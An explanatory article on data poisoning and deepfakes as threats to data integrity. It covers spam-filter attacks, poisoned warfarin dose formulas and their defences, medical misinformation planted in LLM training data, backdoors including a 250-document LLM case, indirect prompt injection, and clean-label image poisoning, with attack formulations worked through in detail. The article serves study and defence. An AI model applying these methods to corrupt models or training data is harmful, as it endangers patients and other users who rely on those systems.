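# Poisoned training data and subtle deepfakes: how they threaten data integrity, and whether attacks will grow more sophisticated

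## What data integrity is and how it can be attacked

Data have integrity when they are genuine and nobody has altered them without authority. Security engineers group integrity with confidentiality (only the right people can read the data) and availability (those people can get the data when they need them). A hospital record loses confidentiality if it leaks, availability if ransomware locks it, and integrity if someone changes the blood group. Losses of integrity are often the hardest to notice because the systems that use the data keep working.

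Machine learning has created two new ways to attack data integrity. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data to make the trained system behave as they want. A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with a generative model to pass as authentic.

Official definitions differ on whether integrity covers such cases. The *data integrity* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a narrow definition, that nobody has altered the data without authorization in storage, in processing or in transit. *Data Integrity*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, also counts accidental corruption as a loss of integrity. An industrial-security standard, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, limits the term to whether the values stay constant and expressly excludes whether their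 source deserves trust. A definition in US law, which NIST also lists, is wider and includes authenticity.

The wider sense of integrity is the useful one here. Suppose someone publishes a page of invented product reviews and a company copies it into a training set. The page passes the narrow test because it is unchanged from what its author wrote. A fully AI-generated video also passes if nobody has edited it since it was generated. Both fail only if integrity also requires data to be what it is presented as.

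### How examples shape a system

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. To set them, a developer collects examples, each an input with the answer that the model ought to give, and starts from arbitrary values. The model computes an answer to an example, and a loss function measures how far off that answer is. The training program then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. The quantity it drives down is the average loss:

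L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ and yᵢ for the input and answer in the i-th of n examples, f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's own answer, and ℓ for the loss.

The formula does not include whether an answer is true. If an attacker adds m examples to the original n, the program minimizes the average over all n + m and moves the parameters towards the attacker's answers just as it does towards everyone else's. The attacker's share of the examples, m/(n + m), is the poison rate. Researchers measure it in records, documents or tokens (words or fragments of words), and rates in different units can't be compared directly.

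A tiny fraction of poisoned examples tends to have a tiny effect when many clean examples address the same question, because the clean examples outweigh the false ones in the average. But an attacker can choose a question the clean data don't cover, such as how to respond when an odd string of characters appears. No clean example then contradicts the attacker's answer, so the model can lower its loss by learning that answer while performing almost as well elsewhere.

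Language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token in text collected mostly from the web, so nobody has to write out answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on learning systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, which is more than any staff could read. Post-training then uses smaller and better controlled data to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. People write good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An outsider will find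 post-training data harder to tamper with, but it is still possible because developers may gather the answers and comparisons from large numbers of contributors.

### The spam-filter attacks of 2004

Spam filters of the early 2000s are a good place to see all this at a small scale, because anyone can follow their parameters by hand. Most of the widely used products relied on a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words. For each word, the filter records the share of spam messages that contain it, a, and the share of legitimate messages that do, b. If a fraction p of all mail is spam, the chance that a message containing the word is spam comes to:

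ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The filter combines these values for all the words in a message, and it updates its counts as new mail arrives.

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed two attacks on spam filters that he had presented at MIT's spam conference in 2004. The first added random words to a short spam message and failed, with only 0.04% of the altered messages getting through. The other attack put a web bug in each message, which is a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. A second Bayesian program used these notifications to learn which added words were associated with messages getting through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. This attack doesn't work if remote images are switched off.

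Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2004, describes an attack that worked without feedback against one filter, SpamBayes. Wittel and Wu padded a short spam with words from a list of common English words and made 1,000 versions for each length of padding. With 100 added words, SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate. With 50, it accepted none but marked 984 as "unsure". Graham-Cumming wrote in a review that 50 words got the spam past the filter, which is a generous reading of that result. The attack never worked against a second filter, CRM114. Critics pointed out that the test messages had very little header information, on which real filters rely heavily.

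Neither attack depends on changing what the target filter has learned, though people called all of this "Bayesian poisoning". The attacker searches for a message that the filter will misclassify with its existing word counts. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked the counts themselves. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages and inserted into the body of every spam message 100 words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. A filter that trains on such mail learns to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam.

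With 100 draws from 1,000 words, any given word lands in nearly 10% of the spam. If a word used to occur in 10% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam, and there are equal amounts of each kind of mail, the chance that a message containing it is spam rises from 17% to about 53%. The word changes from evidence that a message is legitimate to slight evidence that it is spam. In the experiment, the filter caught every spam message, but the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. That implies that the number of legitimate messages wrongly flagged rose from roughly 87 to roughly 235.

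So the attack is sabotage, and it doesn't help the spammer's own mail get delivered. Stern and colleagues doubted that it would work outside the laboratory for this reason. All the big senders would have to take part, and any who dropped out would get more mail delivered than the rivals who kept going. Filters already trained on plenty of clean mail would also change only slowly.

Their poison rate was high, about 17% of all messages. Four years later Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which by then had more than 700,000 downloads, with messages that contained whole dictionaries. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, quoted their finding that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, thought the method very similar to the earlier one and had not seen spammers use it. At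 the other extreme, Graham-Cumming tried flooding a filter with one-word spams in 2006 to dilute its counts. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages, about 97% of the mail in the test, to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. The attacks had different aims, so the comparison is loose, but the poison rate alone is evidently a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

Vassilev and colleagues say the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. But the 2004 spam experiment arguably meets their definition of poisoning too.

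### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

A hospital might use a trained system to flag tumours in scans and a chatbot to look up treatment guidelines. An attacker could target these systems in at least four ways.

In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered or mislabelled scans into the training set before the scan system goes into use. The finished system carries the resulting error in its parameters, so removing the bad scans afterwards does not help until someone retrains or repairs the model.

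An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a trained system, without any change to the training data. An attacker might alter a new scan slightly, often too little for a person to see, so that the system misreads it while a radiologist would still read it correctly. The padded spam messages of Graham-Cumming and of Wittel and Wu are also adversarial examples. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion.

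The chatbot is open to a third attack because it looks up documents while answering, which is called retrieval. A false page among those documents can make an answer wrong even though no model was trained on it. Deleting the page ends the problem at once. Such a page may also contain hidden instructions to the model, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

An attacker can use a deepfake to add a convincing tumour to a healthy patient's scan. The system that reads the scan may be working perfectly when it flags the tumour, and the radiologist sees the tumour too. Because the scan itself has been altered, a more accurate system or a more skilled radiologist does not necessarily help.

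These categories sometimes overlap. A false web page can turn up in a chatbot's search today and in another model's training set next year. Deepfakes can be used to fool machines. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to trick its face verification, some of them with deepfakes. Vassilev and colleagues classify these as evasion.

### How NIST divides poisoning attacks

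The NIST taxonomy sorts poisoning first by what the attacker wants. Availability poisoning degrades the system on nearly everything, as in the experiments of Stern and of Nelson. It is the crudest aim and the easiest to detect, since the ordinary accuracy figures drop. (The name can mislead: the data are corrupt, and what users lose is a working system.)

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output only on a few chosen inputs, such as those involving one company's software or one person's face. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so routine monitoring can easily miss the attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

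A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a pattern or a situation. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class the researchers had chosen. The classifier then assigned new images with the patch to that class. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to influence both the training data and the later input that contains the trigger. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attack produces the intended behaviour. An attack can work with very little poisoned data. One experiment planted backdoors in language models of several sizes with 250 documents.

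The taxonomy then classifies attackers by what they can access. To poison data, an attacker must control some of the training data, but may not control the labels. Someone who submits files to a malware database, for example, cannot decide whether antivirus software will label them harmful. Such an attacker needs clean-label poison, meaning examples whose labels are correct, so that a person checking them sees nothing wrong. Attackers with deeper access can alter the model's parameters or tamper with the training code. Others can only query a finished model or edit the outside documents it retrieves, so they can poison its training only if the developer later trains on what they wrote.

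Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may only see its answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Much of the research assumes white-box knowledge to test the worst case, so an attack that works in the laboratory may not be a practical threat. Secrecy is still a weak defence, because poison designed against a substitute model often works on the real one.

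Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world and list only a few documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's filter. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, so that the service would misclassify that family of malware. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, which let attackers supply bad data and gave them time to experiment.

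### How deepfakes are made

The classic face swap uses an encoder, which compresses any face into a short numerical description of its pose, expression and lighting, and a separate decoder for each person, which learns to rebuild that person's face from such a description. If software passes a video of one person through the encoder and then through the other person's decoder, it gets the second person's face with the first person's expressions, which it can then blend into each frame. Generative adversarial networks train two networks together. One produces images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and each improves in response to the other. Diffusion models learn from real images to which the training program has added increasing amounts of random noise. The network learns to remove the noise, so it can later turn pure noise into a new image, usually guided by a written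 description. The same models can do inpainting, in which the user marks a region of a real picture and the model fills in only that part, matching the light and texture around it. The result is a partial deepfake, in which most of the content is authentic.

### A reader who cannot check the source

Poisoned data and deepfakes exploit the same weakness. A training program has access only to its dataset, and someone who watches a video was usually not there when it was recorded. Both can check an item only against the other information they have, and attackers design clean-label examples and inpainted regions to be consistent with that information.

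To defend spam filters, Stern and colleagues proposed weighting each word's trustworthiness by how hard it would be for a stranger to guess that the user uses it. Common words would count for almost nothing, while the names of friends and private interests would keep their full weight. The filter would then rely on evidence that an outsider could not easily supply. A personal mailbox is full of such evidence, but training data from the open web contains far less of it because strangers wrote nearly all of the text.

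## Small changes to medical data: a drug-dose formula and a medical language model

Warfarin, a blood thinner, leaves doctors little room for error, since too high a dose causes bleeding and too low a dose lets clots form. The right dose differs more than threefold between patients, partly because of their genes. An international consortium has pooled the records of about 5,700 patients so researchers can fit formulas that predict a patient's weekly dose from gene variants, other medicines and demographic details. Someone who corrupts such a formula endangers every patient whose doctor relies on it, whereas an altered scan usually misleads the doctors of one patient.

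Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked formulas of this kind in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They studied regression, in which a system learns to predict a number. Most earlier work on poisoning had dealt with classifiers, where an attacker falsifying a label has only a few wrong labels to choose from. A false dose can be any number in the plausible range, so the attacker can adjust it finely.

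### A problem inside a problem

The attacker can't set the formula's parameters directly. All they can do is add records and let the learner fit a formula to the whole training set. Jagielski and colleagues write this as two nested problems:

choose D_p to maximize W(D′, θ_p),

where θ_p is the θ that minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

D stands for the genuine training records, D_p for the attacker's false ones, and L for the learner's loss. W is the attacker's measure of harm, here the average squared error on a separate set of clean records, D′. The second line is ordinary training on the genuine and false records together. The first line is a search over the false records the attacker might add, and the attacker has to repeat that training to score each candidate set.

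If W covers only certain patients, the same two lines describe a targeted attack. The experiments included only indiscriminate attacks, which NIST calls availability poisoning.

An attacker can't try every possible record when each has 167 inputs, as the warfarin records do after preparation, but linear formulas allow a shortcut. At the best fit, the learner's loss is flat, meaning that no small change to the parameters lowers it. If the attacker slightly changes one false record, the parameters must shift to make the loss flat again, and this condition gives an equation for the shift. The attacker can therefore calculate which small change raises the harm fastest, make it, refit the formula and repeat until the harm stops increasing. This finds a good set of false records, though not necessarily the best one.

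### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose the dose depends only on a whole-number score x from 1 to 5. The data has 20 patient records at each score, and all 100 fit the line dose = 5 + 10x exactly, so doses run from 15 to 55. An attacker adds k records with x = 5 and a dose of 15 instead of the correct 55.

Least squares fits a line in four steps:

1. Find the mean of x and the mean dose.
2. Add up the squared deviations of x from its mean. Call the total Sxx.
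3. For each record, multiply the deviation of x by the deviation of the dose, and add up the products. Call the total Sxy.
4. The slope is Sxy / Sxx, and the intercept is the mean dose minus the slope times the mean of x.

With three false records, the mean of x is (300 + 15)/103 = 3.058 and the mean dose is (3,500 + 45)/103 = 34.42. Sxx is 211.7 and Sxy is 1,883.5, so the slope is 8.90 and the intercept is 7.20. The predicted dose at x = 5 is 7.20 + 5 × 8.90 = 51.7.

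| False records | Mean x | Mean dose | Sxx | Sxy | Slope | Intercept | Predicted dose at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 35.00 | 200.0 | 2,000.0 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 3.058 | 34.42 | 211.7 | 1,883.5 | 8.90 | 7.20 | 51.7 |
| 10 | 3.182 | 33.18 | 236.4 | 1,636.4 | 6.92 | 11.15 | 45.8 |

Poisoning 2.9% of the records (3 of 103) thus lowers the dose at x = 5 by 6%, and poisoning 9.1% (10 of 110) lowers it by 17%. With ten false records, patients at x = 1 instead get about 3 units too much, and those at x = 2 get exactly the right dose.

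The prediction at x = 5 also has a short formula:

(55 + 0.03k × 15) / (1 + 0.03k)

The 0.03 is 1/100 + (5 − 3)²/200, the leverage of a record at x = 5, which measures how strongly a record there affects the fitted line. A record in the middle, at x = 3, has a leverage of only 0.01 because it doesn't tilt the line. This is why the attacker chose the end of the range. If x has to stay between 1 and 5 and the dose between 15 and 55, only the mirror-image position, x = 1 with a dose of 55, does as much damage to the average prediction.

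Jagielski and colleagues found the same pattern in data with many dimensions, where the most effective false records lay near the corners of the permitted range. They used this pattern to build a second, faster attack. It draws random records from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data, moves their values to the corners, and sets each outcome to whichever extreme does more harm. On house-price data, this attack took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full search, and did only somewhat less damage.

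### What happened to the warfarin doses

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on datasets of warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, using 1,400 records from each and poison rates of 4% to 20% of the training records. They report the effect on warfarin doses at the 20% rate for LASSO and ridge regression, two common variants of least squares that penalize large coefficients.

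| Share of patients | Change in dose, LASSO | Change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | at least 93% | at least 88% |
| Half | at least 139% | at least 151% |
| One quarter | at least 224% | at least 274% |
| One tenth | at least 359% | at least 460% |

The paper's introduction describes some of these figures as averages, but its table of results lists quantiles, so "at least" seems correct. A change of more than 100% must be an increase, unless the formula predicts a negative dose. The median patient was on 30 mg a week, and an increase of 139% would raise that to about 72 mg. Half of the patients still had their dose changed by at least 75% when the poison rate was 8%.

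When Jagielski and colleagues designed the false records using a substitute dataset instead of the real training data, the attacks on the warfarin formulas worked about as well, and sometimes better.

These numbers are alarming, but the warfarin study is a poor example of a subtle attack. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists it among prominent real-world cases and says it showed that "small, targeted changes" to biomedical data can misdirect clinical models. The study was a laboratory experiment, its attack was indiscriminate rather than targeted, and its headline figures required one false record for every four genuine ones. A formula that more than doubles the dose for half its patients would also fail the first time someone checked it against patients whose correct dose is known.

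Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, test a more realistic attack. The warfarin dataset had 59 contributors, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of it. Their attacker controls 2% of the data, knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller dataset of the same kind. The attack copies the records of real patients whose doses lie near one end of the range and changes the doses to the other end. Across seven kinds of model, the median error rose by 29%, and the share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about 21%.

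That result is much less dramatic than those from 2018, but more worrying, because one dishonest contributor could cause it, whereas a 20% share would take about a dozen average contributors working together. A hospital might also blame damage of this size on a mediocre formula.

Müller and colleagues also found a limit to the fast corner attack. When it supplied 10% of the training data, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few real patients fall in the corners, so a flexible model can fit the false records there without changing its predictions for anyone else, which a straight line can't do. The copied patients do more harm to flexible models because they directly contradict genuine records, pairing the same inputs with the opposite dose.

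### Throwing out the records that fit worst

False records usually fit the formula badly, and TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, relies on this. TRIM first fits a formula to a random subset of the data, as large as the number of genuine records. It then calculates every record's residual, the gap between the recorded dose and the predicted one. It keeps that many records with the smallest residuals, refits the formula to them, and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

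In the worked example, the simplest starting point is the line fitted to all the records. When there are three false records, each has a residual of 36.7 in size, compared with 3.3 for the genuine patients at x = 5. Dropping the three records with the largest residuals leaves the 100 genuine patients, and the refitted line is again 5 + 10x. With ten false records, the residuals are 30.8 and 9.2, and dropping the ten largest still recovers that line.

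In the experiments, the error of models trained with TRIM stayed within 1% of the error without any poison, for every dataset and attack. Older methods did badly, and some increased the error. On house prices, Huber regression, which gives outliers less weight, had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model. Another method, from Nelson's work on spam filters, rejects a training example if adding it makes the model noticeably worse. This can catch an email containing a whole dictionary, but not a record that does only a little damage by itself.

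An important weakness of TRIM is that it needs an estimate of how many records are false. If the defender in the worked example expects three and there are ten, seven stay in the data and the prediction at x = 5 is 48.1 instead of 55. Guessing too high does no harm in this example because every genuine patient lies exactly on the line. Real patients don't, so if the estimate were too high, TRIM would also throw out genuine patients with unusual needs. Müller and colleagues poisoned the warfarin, loan and housing data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with estimates from 0% to 10%. The error was lowest when the estimate was right and rose when it was too low or too high.

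Their remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing estimates of how much of the data is poisoned and measures the error on the records that remain. This error falls steeply while TRIM is still removing false records, and iTrim stops when it levels off. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim brought the median error back to within 0.3% of the clean value.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, raise a different objection, that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially with the size of the dataset in the worst case. This hardly matters in practice, since Jagielski and colleagues saw it finish within a few dozen rounds. Wen and colleagues suggest an alternative that draws many small random groups of records, fits a formula to each, refits each formula on the records closest to it and keeps the one with the lowest error. If a fifth of the records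 are false, a random group of ten has no false records about 11% of the time, so a few dozen draws will almost certainly include a clean group. Wen and colleagues suggest assuming a poison rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown, which is the kind of overestimate that Müller and colleagues found to harm TRIM's performance.

### When the false records look better than the true ones

Trimming can also fail when the defender knows the exact number of false records. Suppose the attacker in the worked example adds forty records, which make up 29% of the total but two thirds of the records at x = 5. The prediction there falls to 33.2. The genuine records at x = 5 are now 21.8 from the line and the false ones only 18.2, so the first trim removes all twenty genuine records and only half of the false ones. The refitted line predicts 31, which is worse than with no defence. The genuine records now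 have the largest residuals in the dataset, so later rounds exclude them too.

The true line would still be the best answer, since it fits 100 of the 140 records perfectly. TRIM just gets stuck before it reaches it. This matters for the mathematical guarantee that Jagielski and colleagues prove, which covers only the best answer. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. Then there is a group containing a share 1 − α of the genuine records on which the average squared error is at most

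1 + α/(1 − α)

times the loss of the formula trained on clean data. For α = 0.2 this factor is 1.25. The guarantee says nothing about the rest of the genuine records, here a fifth of them. Jagielski and colleagues argue that these will behave like the others if α is small. That is reasonable if they are a random selection, but they could also all be patients with the same rare gene variant.

An attacker can also make the false records less extreme. If real doses scatter by about ten units around the line, a record at x = 5 with a dose of 45 would look normal. The attacker would need about seventeen of these records to lower the prediction as much as three records with a dose of 15 would, and no number of them could lower it below 45.

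Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, build this trade-off into the attacker's objective, which is to maximize a weighted difference between harm and the risk of detection. The weight depends on how much risk the attacker will accept. The risk is lowest for records one standard deviation above or below the clean line, where many genuine records also lie. The researchers tested the attack on four datasets, including one on heart disease but not the warfarin data. At the stealthiest setting, most defences made the model worse than using no defence, because they discarded genuine records and kept the false ones. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss false records at a poison rate of about 24%, even though it was given exactly how many there were.

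I­Trim would probably struggle here too, since the error has no sharp bend if the false records fit as well as the real ones.

These attacks do less harm per record, so they need more records. Jagielski and colleagues thought poisoning rates above 20% unrealistic for attackers who control a few participants in a crowdsourced project. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reply that much industrial training data comes from sensors made by a handful of suppliers, so an attacker can use one vulnerability to compromise thousands of devices with almost no extra effort. That is plausible for factories and perhaps for wearable medical devices, but much less so for a dataset that 59 research contributors assembled by hand.

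Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a model that also estimates its uncertainty. False records that conflict with the genuine ones widen the model's range of plausible doses, and BayesClean rejects records outside that range, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate. It beat most of the other methods once the rate passed 20% to 30%, but neural networks remained hard to protect. DUTI, a competing method that often did well, starts from a small set of records that the defender already trusts. The other methods can only compare the records with one another, which becomes unreliable when enough of them are false.

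### Vaccine misinformation in a language model

A dose formula has a few hundred parameters at most, and its training records fit in a spreadsheet. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues studied data poisoning in language models, which are much larger, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models, by replacing a small part of it with AI-written medical misinformation, and then trained models on the result.

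Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, at the smallest dose of poisoned data, false claims about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. This took 2,000 fake articles, which works out to about 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, each. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than the clean one.

The effect was real but modest. If 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that wrote 100 harmful passages before the poisoning would write about 105 after it. Futurism also wrote that the entire training set becomes likely to propagate errors, which overstates a change of this size. The result is striking mainly because the poison rate was so low, about 2,000 times lower than that of Müller's dishonest contributor.

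The worked example suggests one reason why so little false data can be enough. The forty false records were a minority overall but a majority at x = 5, and their share at that point caused much of the damage. Most of The Pile has nothing to do with vaccines. If, say, 10 million of the 100 billion tokens were about vaccines, a million false ones would make up about a tenth of the model's training data on the subject.

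NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's team works, writes that they injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but the study's abstract describes a simulated attack on a training dataset. Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4 from scratch, so the hospital's wording is probably a slip. Nobody in the study poisoned a commercial chatbot. A real attacker would first have to get the articles into a developer's training data, for instance by hiding them in the invisible code of web pages.

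### Why the exams missed it

Developers usually test medical language models on public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well on these benchmarks as the clean ones.

An exam score can miss this kind of poisoning. For example, a clean model might score 60% on an exam with 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines. If poisoning makes it get two more of the vaccine questions wrong, its score drops by 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation of about 1.5 points either way. A model may also pick out correct answers on an exam but repeat false claims when it writes freely.

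To find an attack on one topic, a tester needs enough questions about that topic, and the attacker chooses the topic.

### Checking answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking what the model writes. Their software compares the medical claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It flags any claim that the graph doesn't support. According to NYU Langone, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models and ran in almost real time on consumer hardware.

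Checking a model's answers could in principle catch false claims however they got into the model. TechSpot noted that the findings also bear on the large amount of medical misinformation that is already online and that nobody planted to poison a model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, corrupted a model more directly, planting false medical facts by editing 1.1% of its weights without touching any training data. That requires access to the model itself, which someone distributing altered copies of an open model would have. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, from October 2025, examines malicious instructions and tampering with the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model.

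Like DUTI in the regression experiments, the graph check relies on a reference that the attacker hasn't touched. But it still misses about one harmful passage in twelve. The catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which could easily make the check impractical. If 20 of 1,000 answers were harmful and the check also flagged a tenth of the sound ones, it would catch about 18 harmful answers and raise 98 false alarms. A graph can't confirm a discovery that nobody has entered yet, and it may not cover claims about drug doses, which the warfarin formulas got wrong. Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for clinicians on JournalFeed, called for studies that compare such validation tools with one another. Carew uses medical chatbots to supplement conventional reference works and remains critical of their answers.

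## Poisoned images that look correct and carry correct labels

The false warfarin records and vaccine articles contained errors that an expert could have found by reading them. An attacker who uses clean-label poison can corrupt image data without any such error, so a person who checks the training set by eye will approve all of it. The first attacks on image networks were much cruder.

### A sticker on a stop sign

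*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first published backdoor, the patch attack mentioned earlier. In its scenario, a customer pays a dishonest supplier to train a network, or downloads one the supplier has already trained. The supplier patches and relabels some of the training images, and the network can fit these only by learning that the patch overrides everything else in the picture.

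Their main experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The patch was about the size of a sticky note, and stop signs with the patch were labeled "speed limit". The trained networks classified more than 90% of these stop signs as speed limits. On ordinary signs their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network, so a customer's tests would find little or nothing wrong. The researchers also stuck a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photo as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

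The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 25%, but that figure appears to come from a version in which the researchers manually amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

Researchers still commonly test attacks that combine a visible patch with a false label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. But anyone who looks through such a training set will see the mislabelled pictures.

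### Similar pixels and similar features

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed the need for a false label. Their attack, feature collision, works because two images can be similar in their pixels or in the features a neural network extracts from them.

Two images can be similar in their pixels or in their features. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255, and two images look the same to a person if nearly all of these numbers roughly agree. An image network transforms a picture layer by layer, and its second-to-last layer produces the features, a list of numbers that summarizes the content. The network in the main experiment produced 2,048 of them. The final layer then only draws a flat boundary through the space of possible features, with dogs on one side, for example,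 and fish on the other.

Tiny changes to the pixels can move the features a long way because the changes add up. Suppose a feature were the sum of all the pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Moving every value up or down at random by 2 steps would typically shift the sum by about 776, because most of the changes would cancel. Choosing each direction to increase the sum would raise it by 301,056. Real features are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to nudge each pixel.

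Say the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photo of a fish as a dog. The fish photo is the target, t. The attacker picks an ordinary photo of a dog as the base, b, and searches for a poison image, p:

p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here argmin_x means the image x that makes the expression smallest, and f(x) is the features of x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish photo, so reducing it moves the poison very close to the fish in feature space. The second term is the squared pixel distance from the dog photo, and keeping it small makes the poison look like a dog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. The picture looks odd if β is too low, and the features stay those of a dog if it is too high.

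A person who sees the result will correctly label it "dog", but the existing network would classify it as a fish. When the developer retrains the final layer on data that include the poison, the fish classification counts as an error, so training moves the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The fish photo has nearly the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too. The photo was never in the training set, so training doesn't move the boundary back to correct its classification.

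Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image among about 1,800 clean images of dogs and fish. The attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack worked just as well when no pixel value could change by more than 2 steps out of 255.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that a perfect score isn't typical. The final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit almost any odd example.

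A single poisoned image fails when the developer retrains every layer. The network corrects the flaw in its early layers that made the dog look like a fish, and the image's features move back among those of the dogs. Shafahi and colleagues got around this with about 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. This worked about 60% of the time for one pair of classes, birds and dogs. Calling these images "clean" is a stretch, though, because an inspector who knew the target might see the faint copy in them.

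Another weakness is that the attacker needs a copy of the network. A different network computes different features, so a poison whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by surrounding the target's features with those of several poisons. If all the poisons are on the dog side of a flat boundary, a target between them must be on that side too.

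A collision can also help reveal a poison, because an image labelled "dog" sits among fish images in feature space. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) look for such mismatches by comparing each training image with its nearest neighbors in that space.

### Matching the direction of training

If the developer trains a network from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to collide with. The attacker again faces the two-level problem of the warfarin formulas, and retraining a deep network to score each choice of poisons would take far too long. An approximation called MetaPoison simulated a few training steps at a time, but it still took as much computing as about 8,900 passes through the training data.

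Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method, gradient matching. With a free hand, an attacker would simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label, for example a photo of an otter labelled "dog". That example would push the network's parameters in a certain direction at each training step. The attacker can't add it, but can alter real photos of dogs so that their combined push has the same direction. Gradient matching minimizes

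B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient (the list of slopes that determines the push) from the mislabelled otter, and g_p is the sum of the gradients from the correctly labelled dogs. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. In a network with only two parameters, g_t might be (3, 4). If g_p is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and B is 0.04, a close match. If g_p is (4, −3), the two are at right angles and B is 1. Whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees, a small enough training step on the dogs also moves the network towards classifying the otter as a dog.

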